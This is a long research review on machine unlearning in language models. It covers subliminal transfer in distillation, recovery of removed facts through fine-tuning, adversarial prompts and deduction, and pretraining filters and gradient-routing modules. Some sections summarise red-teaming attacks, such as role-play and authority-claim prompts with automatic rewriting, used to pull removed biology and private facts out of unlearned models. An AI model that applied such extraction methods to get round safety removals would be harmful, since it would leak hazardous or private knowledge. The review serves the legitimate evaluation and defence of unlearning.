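| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

When students trained on the teacher's full probabilities instead, teacher-student pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. But those probabilities can include the trait itself. A teacher with a preference for bears gives "bear" a slightly higher probability in many places, and a student can copy this whatever its starting weights. In a related experiment that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the comparison. Transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one almost disappeared, but some remained between copies of the same model. Transfer that doesn't depend on visible traces of the trait may therefore still rely on shared weights.

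A student with new starting weights can therefore still learn removed knowledge that shows in a restricted teacher's output probabilities. An experimenter can check for such knowledge before distilling by measuring whether the teacher gives the removed answers a higher probability than a never-taught model does, even if the teacher never produces those answers.

### What this implies for a partly noised student

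UNDO damages the student's weights, but they stay much closer to the teacher's than one would expect from adding noise. If the trained weights are about as large as the noise before scaling, then with $\beta=0.1$ the damaged weights have a correlation with the teacher's of about 0.99 at $\alpha=0.6$ and 0.93 at $\alpha=0.8$. The correlation was exactly 1 in the Gemma experiment, where $\beta$ was zero, because UNDO only shrank every weight by the same factor.

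The calculation for the digit network also applies to this student if the damage is small. Training the damaged copy to imitate the suppressed model would pull it back toward the suppressed model's weights and any hidden knowledge they contain. Those weights reproduce the teacher's outputs perfectly, so the distillation loss doesn't penalize the student for returning to them. If the damage is heavy, the approximation no longer holds, and the calculation can't predict which way the student will move.

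In Lee and colleagues' tests, heavily damaged students relearned Korean and arithmetic about as slowly as models never taught them, so any pull toward the teacher was too weak to matter. Lightly damaged students resisted relearning only weakly. Such a pull could explain this, but a simpler explanation is that light damage leaves more of the skill in place.

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy version as both teacher and student. Transfer of animal preferences became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model. They conclude that the signal travels through accidental connections that the two copies share. UNDO damages only the student. Strong noise should disrupt these connections, but damage that mostly shrinks the weights may preserve them. The experiment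 tested neither case.

None of these studies of subliminal learning used an unlearned teacher with a partly damaged student. Lee and colleagues' experiments already cover most of the relevant combinations, however:

| Student's starting weights | Never-taught teacher | Unlearned teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Relearned quickly | – |
| Partly damaged copy of the unlearned model | Not tested | Relearned more slowly the greater the damage |
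| Random | Relearned about as slowly as the teacher | Relearned much more slowly than the teacher |

Testing the untested combination would distinguish the two explanations. An experimenter could make two identical damaged copies of an unlearned model, then distill one from the unlearned model and the other from a never-taught model. If the first relearns faster, the unlearned teacher's outputs passed on something that helps relearning. If both relearn equally fast, but faster than the never-taught model, the advantage comes from what survived the damage. A third student could start from the original model's untrained weights, the setup in which the digit network learned to read digits it had never seen.

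Invented facts would make this a sharper test than Korean or multiplication. Lee and colleagues measured how fast a broad skill returned in their toy worlds, and a student could pass such a test while keeping a few specific facts. With random birthdays, the experimenter could give each student the held-out test. It would be worth including STIFLE, a method from *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) that detects and blocks subliminal transfer without knowing the trait in advance. It assumes that the teacher shows the trait consistently across tasks, but an unlearned teacher may not show the removed facts on any of them.

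## Supplying or deducing the knowledge without changing the weights

Most people who use a model can't fine-tune or distill it, but they can choose what to put in the prompt. If a restricted model then states a removed fact, the possible explanations are the same as after fine-tuning: the fact was still in the weights, the prompt supplied it, or the model deduced it from knowledge it was allowed to keep.

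Suppose a developer has removed the fact that Ann is Bob's mother from a model that knows an invented family.

| Where the answer came from | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The restricted model's weights | Told to play the family's historian, the model names Ann | A never-taught model doesn't name her when given the same prompt |
| The prompt | The prompt includes Bob's birth announcement | A never-taught model names Ann too, and both models name Eve if the announcement does |
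| Deduction | The model recalls that Ann is Dora's mother and that Dora is Bob's sister | A never-taught model that learned the same facts about Dora names Ann too |

The never-taught model has to know everything the restricted model was meant to keep. Otherwise it can't make the same deductions, and the experimenter will mistake the restricted model's deductions for memories.

One prompt can do several of these things at once, so, as with harmless fine-tuning, the useful measure is how much more the restricted model gains from it than the never-taught one. If the prompt states the answers, both models will score close to 100% and the scores can't distinguish them, so partial hints make a better test. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses such hints on models that answer questions about pictures, adding text that is related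 to the forgotten person or object but doesn't identify it.

### Drawing out what the weights still hold

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, tested six unlearning methods on TOFU's fictitious authors. They presented the work in a Microsoft Research post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, in November 2026. Four of the methods, NPO, RMU, SimNPO and AltPO, change the weights of the model, Llama-3.2-3B. SimNPO is a variant of NPO that omits the comparison with the original model, and AltPO is a variant that also rewards plausible alternative answers. The other two methods try to steer the model through its input without changing its weights.

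The researchers first measured forget quality, a score that Maini and colleagues introduced with TOFU. For each question, they compared the probability a model gives the right answer with the probabilities it gives wrong ones, then tested whether these ratios differ from those of a model that was never taught the knowledge. The score is the test's p-value, so a value near 1 means the test detected no difference. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO scored between 0.919 and 0.999 whether the model had to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. RMU scored between 0.466 and 0.765, and the two input-based methods fell below 0.01 with 20 authors.

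The researchers then tried to extract the facts about two forgotten authors from the four models with changed weights. They asked 40 questions in eight styles, including role play, claims of authority and passages for the model to complete. When a prompt failed, another language model rewrote it and tried again. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as recovery.

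| Method | Forget quality | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |

The two columns disagree partly because of how forget quality is measured. With only 40 questions, the test rejects a match at the usual 5% level only if the distributions of the two sets of ratios differ by about 30 percentage points at some point. The score also depends on probabilities, not on what the model writes. Even the plainest of the eight styles, which asked for a full factual answer, had recovery rates of 78% to 83%. Much of the gap may therefore come from scoring the model in two different ways, rather than from the difference between ordinary and hostile questions.

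Some of the replies must have come from the weights. The AltPO model reproduced, almost word for word, the training data's claim that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt, which nobody could guess. But the paper's main example of recovery is the SimNPO model's reply that this author was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from his surname. Another question, about how an author's identity influenced his work, mentions that identity, so the prompt supplies a good part of the answer. The judge also made mistakes, such as giving 0.739 to a reply that described the author's parents as an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. A human reviewer agreed with the judge on seven replies out of ten.

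Gupta and colleagues report no results for a never-taught model given the same prompts, so the recovery rates are hard to interpret. If such a model scored 30%, NPO's 72.8% would be 74% of the way from that score to the score of the model with no unlearning, but only 47% of the way if the never-taught model scored 60%. Computing forget quality requires a never-taught model anyway, so running the prompts on it would have taken little extra work. The never-taught model should also get its own rewritten prompts.

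The same paper reports almost no leakage when the researchers asked the questions in seven other languages without any special framing. Only 2.95% of the replies passed the threshold, and none in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. The researchers scored these replies with ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording. If the reference answers were in English, a correct reply in Arabic would have scored close to zero, so this result is weak evidence that asking in another language fails to bring out the facts.

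*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) used the real biology and computer security questions in WMDP. It put increasingly relevant material before each question, ranging from Wikipedia paragraphs to other questions from the same test with their answers. It also tried several automatic methods for writing attack prompts, but dropped one because its prompts often contained clues or parts of the answers, the problem Feng and colleagues had warned about.

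On direct biology questions, Llama-3-8B scored 25% after RMU and 26% after SimNPO. With the most effective attack prompts, the RMU model reached only 28%, but the SimNPO model reached 60%, not far below the original's 69%. The attacks probably failed on the RMU model largely because RMU had damaged its ability to handle the whole field, which would make any prompt about that field ineffective. On safe questions about neighboring topics, the RMU model scored 26%, while the original answered all of them correctly.

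The held-out design can also be used without training, by putting some of the removed answers in the prompt and asking for others. In a synthetic world, the prompt could list 100 of the removed birthdays and ask for one that is not on the list. If the list helps the restricted model more than it helps a model that was never taught the birthdays, then the restricted model still holds some of the unlisted birthdays in its weights.

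### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that even perfect removal doesn't stop a capable model from using knowledge that someone puts back. They call this "ununlearning". Their example is a small world in which every concept is built from simpler ones:

- A cat has ears, eyes and a tail.
- A tiger is a cat that is big and striped.
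- A zebra is big and striped, and it gallops.

Suppose a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger from a model so that it will never reason about tigers. The model still needs "big" and "striped" to understand zebras, and it knows what a cat is. A user can write that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing "big" and "striped" as well would prevent this, but the model would no longer understand zebras.

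If $M$ is the original model, $\hat M$ the restricted one and $x$ a question about the removed subject, the claim is that for some added text $c$,

$$\hat M(c+x)\approx M(x).$$

The argument also applies to a model that was never taught the subject, so a better unlearning method cannot avoid it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers who want to prevent a particular use of a model must also filter its inputs and outputs. They expect these filters to be imperfect, partly because whether a question is harmful can depend on its context.

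The paper reports no experiment, and the importance of its argument depends on how much text $c$ must contain. One sentence is enough to describe a tiger because the model already has the concepts needed. A random birthday can't be worked out from other concepts, so the user must already know it. For a skill such as troubleshooting laboratory work, the user might need many pages and would have to know which ones to look for. A restriction can therefore still make a user do more work. An experimenter can measure how much by giving increasing amounts of text to a model that was never taught the knowledge and recording its score at each length.

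O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment on real text in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. The models withstood long fine-tuning attacks. To find out what would happen if a model could look things up, the researchers had a language model write multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer without the abstract, and that a non-expert would find hard without it but trivial with it.

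Both the filtered models and the model trained on unfiltered data did well when the abstract was in the prompt. A model that was never taught the facts should behave this way. Filtering had kept facts out of the weights but left the models able to read about biology.

Models treated with Circuit Breakers, the unlearning method that redirects activations, did badly even when given an abstract that contained the answer. This helps a developer who wants to block a use of the model, and the researchers recommend combining the two defenses. But it is also evidence that the method did not simply remove the knowledge. A model that merely lacked the facts could have read them in the abstract, so something in the treated model was interfering with its use of the text. All of the defenses failed when the researchers fine-tuned a model first and then gave it the abstracts.

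An open-book test is a useful check on any unlearned model that appears to have lost its knowledge. If the unlearned model scores well below the never-taught model when both have the answer in the prompt, its low closed-book score may also come from suppression or damage.

### Deducing a removed fact from kept ones

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied facts that follow from one another. Five facts about the family of Ann and Bob are enough to show the difficulty:

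1. Ann is Bob's mother.
2. Ann's husband is Carl.
3. Carl is Bob's father.
4. Ann is Dora's mother.
5. Dora is Bob's sister.

If this world has no stepparents or half-siblings, the two facts about Carl imply that Ann is Bob's mother, and so do the two facts about Dora. If a developer removes only the statement that Ann is Bob's mother, either pair of facts still implies it. To prevent this, the developer also has to remove one fact about Carl and one about Dora. There are four ways to do this, each removing three facts in total.

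Removing enough facts to prevent the deduction is called deep unlearning. A minimal set is one from which no fact can be left out without reopening a route. If $U$ is the set of facts that a method actually removed, the paper scores the method by

$$\text{recall}=\max_{S}\frac{|U\cap S|}{|S|},$$

where $S$ ranges over the minimal sets. A second score, accuracy, is the share of facts outside the best-matching set that the model still knows. If a method removed fact 1 and Ann's marriage to Carl, it would have removed two of the three facts in a minimal set, for a recall of 67%. It would also have kept everything else, for an accuracy of 100%. But the facts about Dora would still reveal Bob's mother. Only a recall of 100% closes every route.

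Wu and colleagues built a world of 100 fictitious people over four generations, with 400 family relations, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules of deduction. They fine-tuned four language models on the facts, then tried to remove 55 family relations, one at a time, with gradient ascent, NPO, the task-vector method and the method behind "Who's Harry Potter". They adjusted the strength of each method and recorded how many of the other facts the models retained once recall reached 80%.

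| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 66% | 53% | 56% | 13% |
| Phi-1.5 | 62% | 41% | 56% | 21% |
| Llama-2-7B | 77% | 69% | 64% | 7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 72% | 74% | 63% | 19% |

Even in the best case, removing one fact also removed 23% of the others. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone with little loss, so the damage came from trying to remove the supporting facts as well, of which there could be more than ten. The damage was greater to other family relations than to birthplaces and jobs. These results make the methods look somewhat better than they are, because at a recall of 80% there is still at least one way to deduce the target. But the researchers could search only a sample of the minimal sets, which may have made recall look lower than it was.

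A program worked out the deductions from the rules, so the experiment shows what a person could conclude by asking the models for the supporting facts. It doesn't show whether the models would combine those facts themselves. To test that, an experimenter could compare the answer a model gives immediately with the one it gives after reasoning at length.

The experimenter could also build a conflict into the world, so that a deduced answer differs from a remembered one. Suppose the original model learns that Ann is Bob's mother, but also that Bob's father is Carl and Carl's wife is Eve. After the developer removes the statement about Ann, a model that names Eve as Bob's mother has probably deduced the answer, while one that names Ann has remembered it.

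### Cutting the routes in larger models

Later work looks for the routes to a removed fact in what a particular model knows, rather than in a fixed list of facts. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) question the model to find related facts from which it might infer the removed one, then use a strong language model as an adversary to judge whether the inference works. They also allow for facts the model knows only partly.

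Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, also remove the facts they find. They used two much larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, and 100 relations from the Harry Potter books. Their method finds chains of facts that lead to the target, partly by looking for related names that appear in the model's activations but not in its replies. It gives each fact a score that rises with the model's confidence in it, then picks the set of facts with the lowest total score that breaks every chain. If the model were 90% sure that Ann is married to Carl and 60% sure that Carl is Bob's father, the method would remove the second fact.

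The table gives their results for NPO with an added retain loss. The forgetting score measures how far the model's confidence fell in the weakest fact of each chain, where 1 is best. Nearby knowledge is the share of questions about neighboring facts on which the model still gives its original answer.

| Facts removed | Qwen: forgetting | Qwen: nearby knowledge | Gemma: forgetting | Gemma: nearby knowledge |
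|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.555 | 95% | 0.387 | 93% |
| Target and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 61% | 0.999 | 20% |
| Target and the cheapest cut | 0.883 | 89% | 0.583 | 84% |

The minimum cut worked well on Qwen but much less well on Gemma, where the search had found fewer of the chains. Its average forgetting score on Qwen also fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, so a developer with a long list of facts to remove can't assume that results on a short list will hold.

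A damaged model can get a high forgetting score. When the researchers used plain gradient ascent on Gemma to remove every supporting fact, the model scored a perfect 1.000 for forgetting, but its scores for nearby knowledge and reasoning both dropped to zero. Like the study of the invented family, this one measured whether the supporting facts were still available, not whether the model could deduce the target. It also did not fine-tune the models again, so the supporting facts may only have been suppressed.

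### Inferring a fact that no training text states

A model can also piece a fact together during training, but then the weights change and the fact ends up in them. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and places with names like "City 50337". One of these places was Paris, but no document said so. They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away, so that the model couldn't just pick a close neighbor, and added noise to the distances so that it couldn't match them to memorized figures.

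When the researchers asked the model which city each code name stood for, it was right 56% of the time on average. When they asked about typical food there, with dishes from neighboring countries as the wrong options, it gave the right answer a 57% probability. It did this without writing out any reasoning or seeing any of the distances in the prompt. The same model essentially failed when the researchers put up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt instead of training it on them, although they had not let it reason step by step, nor had they tried to improve this version of the test.

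Four other tasks gave similar but uneven results. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of unnamed arithmetic functions could often write down the function. In a harder version, where two functions were mixed together without names, they beat the baseline but did poorly. Models trained on single coin flips learned how biased the coin was, which required combining evidence from more than 100 documents.

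GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, but they thought it unlikely that 2024 models could deduce dangerous knowledge, which would involve far more complicated evidence. Models have improved much since then, so that judgment needs a new test.

The experiment makes it harder to choose a never-taught model for a synthetic world. If the developer deletes every sentence that says City 50337 is Paris but leaves the distances in, a model trained on the rest may learn the fact anyway. An experimenter can train two comparison models, one without the statements and one without the statements or the distances. The difference between their scores shows how much a model can infer from the distances alone. If the restricted model outscores both, its weights have kept something from the deleted statements.

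### Does this recovery count against a restriction?

Whether recovering the knowledge counts as a failure depends on what the developer promised. If the promise was that the knowledge is gone from the weights, recovery counts as a failure only to the extent that it exceeds what a model never taught the knowledge can do. For example, repeating a birthday given in the prompt doesn't break that promise.

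A promise that nobody can use the model for a certain purpose is much broader, and knowledge in the prompt can break it. Shumailov and colleagues restrict their argument to this kind of promise and leave out unlearning for privacy. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model with a search tool may add little to the danger, since the user could have searched without it. This seems right for a single fact but less so when the model can combine and explain sources that the user wouldn't understand. O'Brien and colleagues also see a benefit in models that can use supplied knowledge but don't hold it, because a company that controls access to its model could let trusted users connect it to a database of sensitive material and keep everyone else out.

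Deduction is harder to classify because two reasonable standards conflict. Suppose a restricted model works out who Bob's mother is from the facts about Carl. This is acceptable by the standard of the never-taught model, since a model that never saw the deleted sentence would do the same, but it is a failure by the standard of deep unlearning. The first standard may be enough if Ann only wants her own record deleted. But if she wants nobody to learn from the model that Bob is her son, the developer also has to remove facts about Carl or Dora, who may not have asked for that.

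Removing every fact that supports a piece of dangerous knowledge would soon mean removing ordinary textbook science. What a model can deduce from that science also depends on how well it reasons. Facts that are safe to leave in one model may not be safe in its successor, or in the same model when it has longer to think. Anyone who claims that a fact can't be deduced therefore needs to name the model, the facts it kept and how much reasoning the test allowed.

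## Filtering or confining knowledge during pretraining

Unlearning usually leaves enough of the knowledge in the weights for fine-tuning to revive it. Developers can avoid this by acting during pretraining. They can filter the knowledge out of the training data, and if the filter is perfect, the model never learns it and fine-tuning has nothing to revive. They can also confine the knowledge to designated weights, so they know where it is and can delete it.

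Both approaches need labels that show which documents teach the target knowledge, but web text has no such labels. The experiments with synthetic stories therefore start with exact labels and hide some of them.

### What a filter misses

A filter that catches nearly all hazardous text tends to remove a lot of harmless text too. Shilov and colleagues cite the biology classifier in Deep Ignorance, which found 98% of the hazardous documents. But only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, and filtering with it removed more than 8% of the training data.

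Models can also learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned some basic French from occasional phrases in its English training documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, aiming to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They trained classifiers to mark medical tokens in educational web text, then skipped those tokens when updating the weights and, in some runs, also replaced them with a placeholder. In models with 521 million weights, token filtering raised the loss on medical text as much as removing whole documents did, with less damage to biology.

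The effect grew as model size increased from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When the filter removed whole documents instead, the largest model did only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/30 of the compute.

Loss is a measure slightly biased in this method's favor, because the training directly prevents the model from learning to predict medical tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore also trained their largest models to answer questions. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable decline in other subjects. They also report that filtering resisted fine-tuning ten times as well as a leading unlearning method.

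Poor labels made filtering less effective, but Rathi and Radford could compensate by removing more tokens, including doubtful ones, if they had enough compute for pretraining. Shilov and colleagues are less optimistic because larger models learn more from each example, so a few missed documents could matter more as models grow.

### Letting only some weights learn

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed keeping the labeled documents and controlling which weights learn from them. They trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands, which were about a fifth of the stories. They added extra neurons to some layers, directed what the model learned from labeled forest stories to those neurons, and deleted them after training. A little fine-tuning on other stories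 then repaired some of the damage caused by the deletion.

When only some of the forest stories were labeled, gradient routing removed more knowledge than filtering did, even after the researchers fine-tuned the models on 64 forest stories. Filtering resisted fine-tuning best when all the forest stories were labeled. In that case, gradient routing did no better than RMU once the researchers corrected for its general damage to the model.

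They attribute the advantage when labels are incomplete to an effect they call absorption. The extra neurons learn about forests from the labeled forest stories. When the model trains on an unlabeled forest story, those neurons already help predict the text, so the other weights have less error to learn from.

Shilov and colleagues' version, selective gradient masking, splits the weights in every layer into a designated part and the rest. In each layer of their story model, the designated part has 64 of the 2,048 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads, which let the model draw on earlier tokens. Training then treats data differently depending on its label.

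| Training text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as target | All | Designated only |
| Labeled as permitted | All but the designated ones | All but the designated ones |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

For target text, the program calculates the gradient for every weight as usual, then sets it to zero outside the designated part:

$$\nabla_{\theta_{\text{rest}}}L=0 .$$

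The permitted text teaches the model to manage without the designated weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero.

Cloud and colleagues had instead blocked the gradients at the neurons' outputs. This distorted the gradients in earlier layers and still let target text change some of the weights that remained after the deletion.

### Spanish stories with missing labels

Shilov and colleagues tested their method by trying to remove a model's knowledge of Spanish. They had a language model translate a collection of synthetic English children's stories into Spanish, then trained a 64-million-weight model on both versions, about 1.2 billion tokens. With perfect labels, they marked every Spanish story as target text and a quarter of the English stories as permitted, and left the rest unlabeled. They then moved more and more Spanish stories into the unlabeled group.

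Filtering failed when it missed even a few Spanish stories, because the filtered model's loss on Spanish then dropped sharply. The masked model's loss fell much more slowly. With 1% of the Spanish stories unlabeled, the masked model ended up almost as bad at Spanish as a perfectly filtered one. But the masked model learned English more slowly, and finished training about as good at English as a model trained with a 99% filter was after 80% of its training.

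The researchers compared models of different sizes using their leakage score, which measures how much a model learns from unlabeled target text. A filter's leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from the stories the filter misses. The masked model's leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabeled. At 40%, the model read about 287 million unlabeled Spanish tokens and learned no more from them than an ordinary model would from 6 million.

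Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. This is encouraging, but an eightfold range is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger. The designated part also stayed the same size while the rest of the network and the training data grew, so we can't tell which change reduced the leakage. The researchers calculated leakage without their usual correction for words that become unreasonably improbable after the deletion, so some of the apparent loss of Spanish may be this kind of damage. Leakage also measures how well the model predicts Spanish just after the deletion, not how quickly it would relearn the language.

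To look for signs of absorption, they also gave a model trained with perfect labels new stories without masking, and measured the size of the gradients each language produced in each group of weights. Spanish stories mainly affected the designated weights and English stories mainly affected the others. But in the other weights, the gradients from Spanish were almost as large as those from English. The researchers suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

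Masking is useful mainly when labels are incomplete. In tests with many combinations of labeling errors, masking usually removed more Spanish than filtering did. But when the labels caught every Spanish story, filtering removed just as much without slowing the model's learning of English.

### Relearning biology from Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues next trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier and contained real mistakes. The weak filter removed only articles labeled as biology. The strict filter also removed articles labeled as medicine, chemistry, or earth and environment.

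They then fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of a model trained on everything. The table also gives each method's compute penalty, which is how much less compute the unfiltered model would have needed to reach the same loss. A negative penalty means the restricted model did better than the unfiltered one.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn | Penalty on general knowledge | Penalty on neighboring sciences |
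|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | – | – |
| Weak filter | 85 million | −10% | 7% |
| Strict filter | 92 million | −15% | 67% |
| Gradient masking | 92 million | 5% | 38% |

The filtered models did better on general knowledge because they were trained on a larger amount of general text with the same compute. The paper reports a 6% masking penalty.

The masked model resisted relearning as well as the strictly filtered one did and kept more of the neighboring sciences. But when the researchers compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general loss, it relearned biology about as quickly as the weakly filtered one. Its loss on biology also fell faster at first, which the researchers take as a sign that some of the knowledge was only superficially gone. The gap between 85 and 92 million tokens is 25 training steps, and all the reported step counts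 are multiples of 25, so the gap may only reflect the measurement interval. The gap between these three methods and RMU is far larger than any of these uncertainties.

The masked model had not learned much biology even before the deletion, when its loss on biology was what the unfiltered model would have reached with 85% less compute. A looser version, which let target text update more of the weights, learned biology much better. Its loss was equivalent to using 30% less compute before the deletion and 88% less after it. An experimenter who wants to show that a method confined some knowledge should therefore test the model before the deletion too, because if the model never knew the subject well, the method has mostly acted as a filter.

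### Several removable modules in one model

Roland and colleagues used gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method for developers who want to offer several versions of a model, such as one with knowledge of advanced virology for approved laboratories and one without it for everyone else. Filtering would require a separate training run for each version. For each restricted subject, GRAM adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to every layer, and the developer can delete or switch off any module after training.

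When the model trains on virology text, the shared weights and the virology module make the prediction together. Training always updates the module on this text but updates the shared weights only some of the time. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the model works well whichever modules are present.

The synthetic test used two million children's stories sorted into 48 topics. Roland and colleagues trained a model with 26 million weights and gave four of the topics, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline, their own modules. In one story opening, a boy called Samuel woke before dawn to a strange whirring sound. With the alien module on, the model continued the story with a small glowing alien. With the module off, it wrote that Samuel looked out and saw tiny robots working in the fields.

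The researchers compared GRAM with filtering, maximum entropy unlearning, and a LoRA method that trains a model without the four topics and then trains a set of added weights for each topic. All the methods except filtering used the same total compute. The scores below are compute ratios, where 1 matches a model trained on everything. For the last column, they fine-tuned each model on 128 sequences from each removed topic.

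| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The filtered models were never taught the removed topics, so their scores are the target for the last two columns. GRAM nearly matches them. Maximum entropy appears to remove some of the knowledge, but fine-tuning brings almost all of it back.

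LoRA's lower scores probably come from less training, which would also explain its low score on general stories. They aren't evidence of better removal, because deleting the added weights leaves exactly the model that trained without the four topics, and that model can't contain less knowledge of them than a filtered model does. Stories are also an insensitive test of relearning. Even a model never taught the topics reaches 0.87 after a little fine-tuning, which leaves only about 0.13 between perfect removal and none.

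How often the shared weights learn from restricted stories makes a large difference. When the shared weights never learned from them, the score on removed topics after fine-tuning was 0.78, but the model was worse at general stories and at the topics it was supposed to keep. When they always learned from them, the score rose to 0.97, about as bad as maximum entropy. The researchers set the frequency to 30% for the stories. With 20 modules instead of four, the kept and removed topics were still clearly separated, although removal was somewhat weaker.

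### Real subjects and missing labels

Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for specialized code. To keep the models from telling the subjects apart by format alone, they included general scientific papers processed in the same way as the restricted ones.

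GRAM and LoRA again came close to filtering, both before and after fine-tuning on half a million tokens from each removed subject. Fine-tuning reversed most of the maximum entropy unlearning. GRAM did better than LoRA when the researchers switched on the modules for several subjects at once. With all four modules on, GRAM's performance on virology stayed the same, but LoRA's got worse in every subject.

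They also removed half of the labels at random and repeated the experiment with 400 million weights. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabeled text as general text. GRAM switched on all its modules for that text and let every weight learn from it. After its modules were all deleted, GRAM scored 0.60 on the restricted subjects, while filtering and LoRA both scored 0.85. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96 and the other two both scored 0.99.

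This agrees with the forest and Spanish experiments. The researchers suggest absorption as the cause but did not test that explanation. They also had to make the modules much smaller for the method to work well with missing labels, so a developer can't assume that settings chosen for complete labels will work when some are missing. The scores of 0.60 and 0.85 were measured before any fine-tuning, so Cloud and colleagues' test with 64 forest stories is still the best evidence that confined knowledge stays removed when labels are missing.

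### What the scaling trend means

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. In each, they kept the virology module and deleted the other three. Larger models had lower compute ratios on the removed subjects, both before and after fine-tuning. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size.

Part of the trend after fine-tuning comes from the design of the test. The researchers used the same half a million tokens per subject for every model, but larger models had more training data. That amount was about a fifth of the original's training text on the subject for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. The researchers acknowledge that some decline in recovery would be expected even if larger models were no harder to attack. An experimenter could add a second series of tests in which the fine-tuning data grows with the training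 data.

The trend before fine-tuning doesn't have this problem and matches Rathi and Radford's results with filtering. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on every subject mostly by learning general features of language, which a filtered model learns too. Larger models also learn the details of each subject, which they can't learn from text on other subjects.

Despite both results, the larger filtered models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues stress. Judging what an attacker could do with a model therefore requires a fixed standard, such as the share of dangerous questions it answers correctly, as well as the comparison with an original. The 2-billion and 5-billion results come from single training runs. At 5 billion, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology, which the researchers attribute to a change in how they combined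 gradients.

### Separate neurons for every source

GRAM needs a module for each restricted subject, which is impractical for a developer who may have to remove any one of millions of documents. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a method for this case, developed at about the same time as GRAM. Its models, called NULLs, have 500 shared neurons in each layer and a pool of 8,000 others. Each source, such as a Wikipedia article, gets 100 random neurons from the pool, and a neuron in the pool is active only when the model reads a source it was assigned to.

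The shared neurons can learn an article's facts, but they also receive conflicting updates from every other article. The article's own neurons receive far fewer conflicting updates, so they learn its particular facts first. After that, little error is left to correct, and whatever the shared neurons had learned about those facts fades.

The researchers trained a model with a billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles. To remove an article, they switched off its neurons and used those of the most similar article instead. The model lost facts that appeared only in the removed article, but kept facts that appeared elsewhere or that a model never trained on the article could infer. These results closely matched those of retraining without the article. Gradient ascent and NPO damaged the model's knowledge of related articles about as fast as they removed its knowledge of the target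 article.

To test relearning, they trained another model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books, switched off the books' neurons, and fine-tuned the model on part of the books. Its loss on the rest of the books fell at about the same rate as that of a model trained without them. The same fine-tuning undid unlearning by NPO within ten steps.

Those results depend on the neurons staying off. Anyone who has the weights could switch them back on, so a developer who releases the model would have to set them to zero. That would also damage the model's knowledge of other articles, because articles share some neurons. Zeroing one article's neurons removes, on average, about 1.25 of the 100 that each other article uses. After 55 deletions, about half the pool would be gone. The method therefore seems better suited to a company that keeps control of its model and has many removal requests, or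 to a public release with only a few removals.

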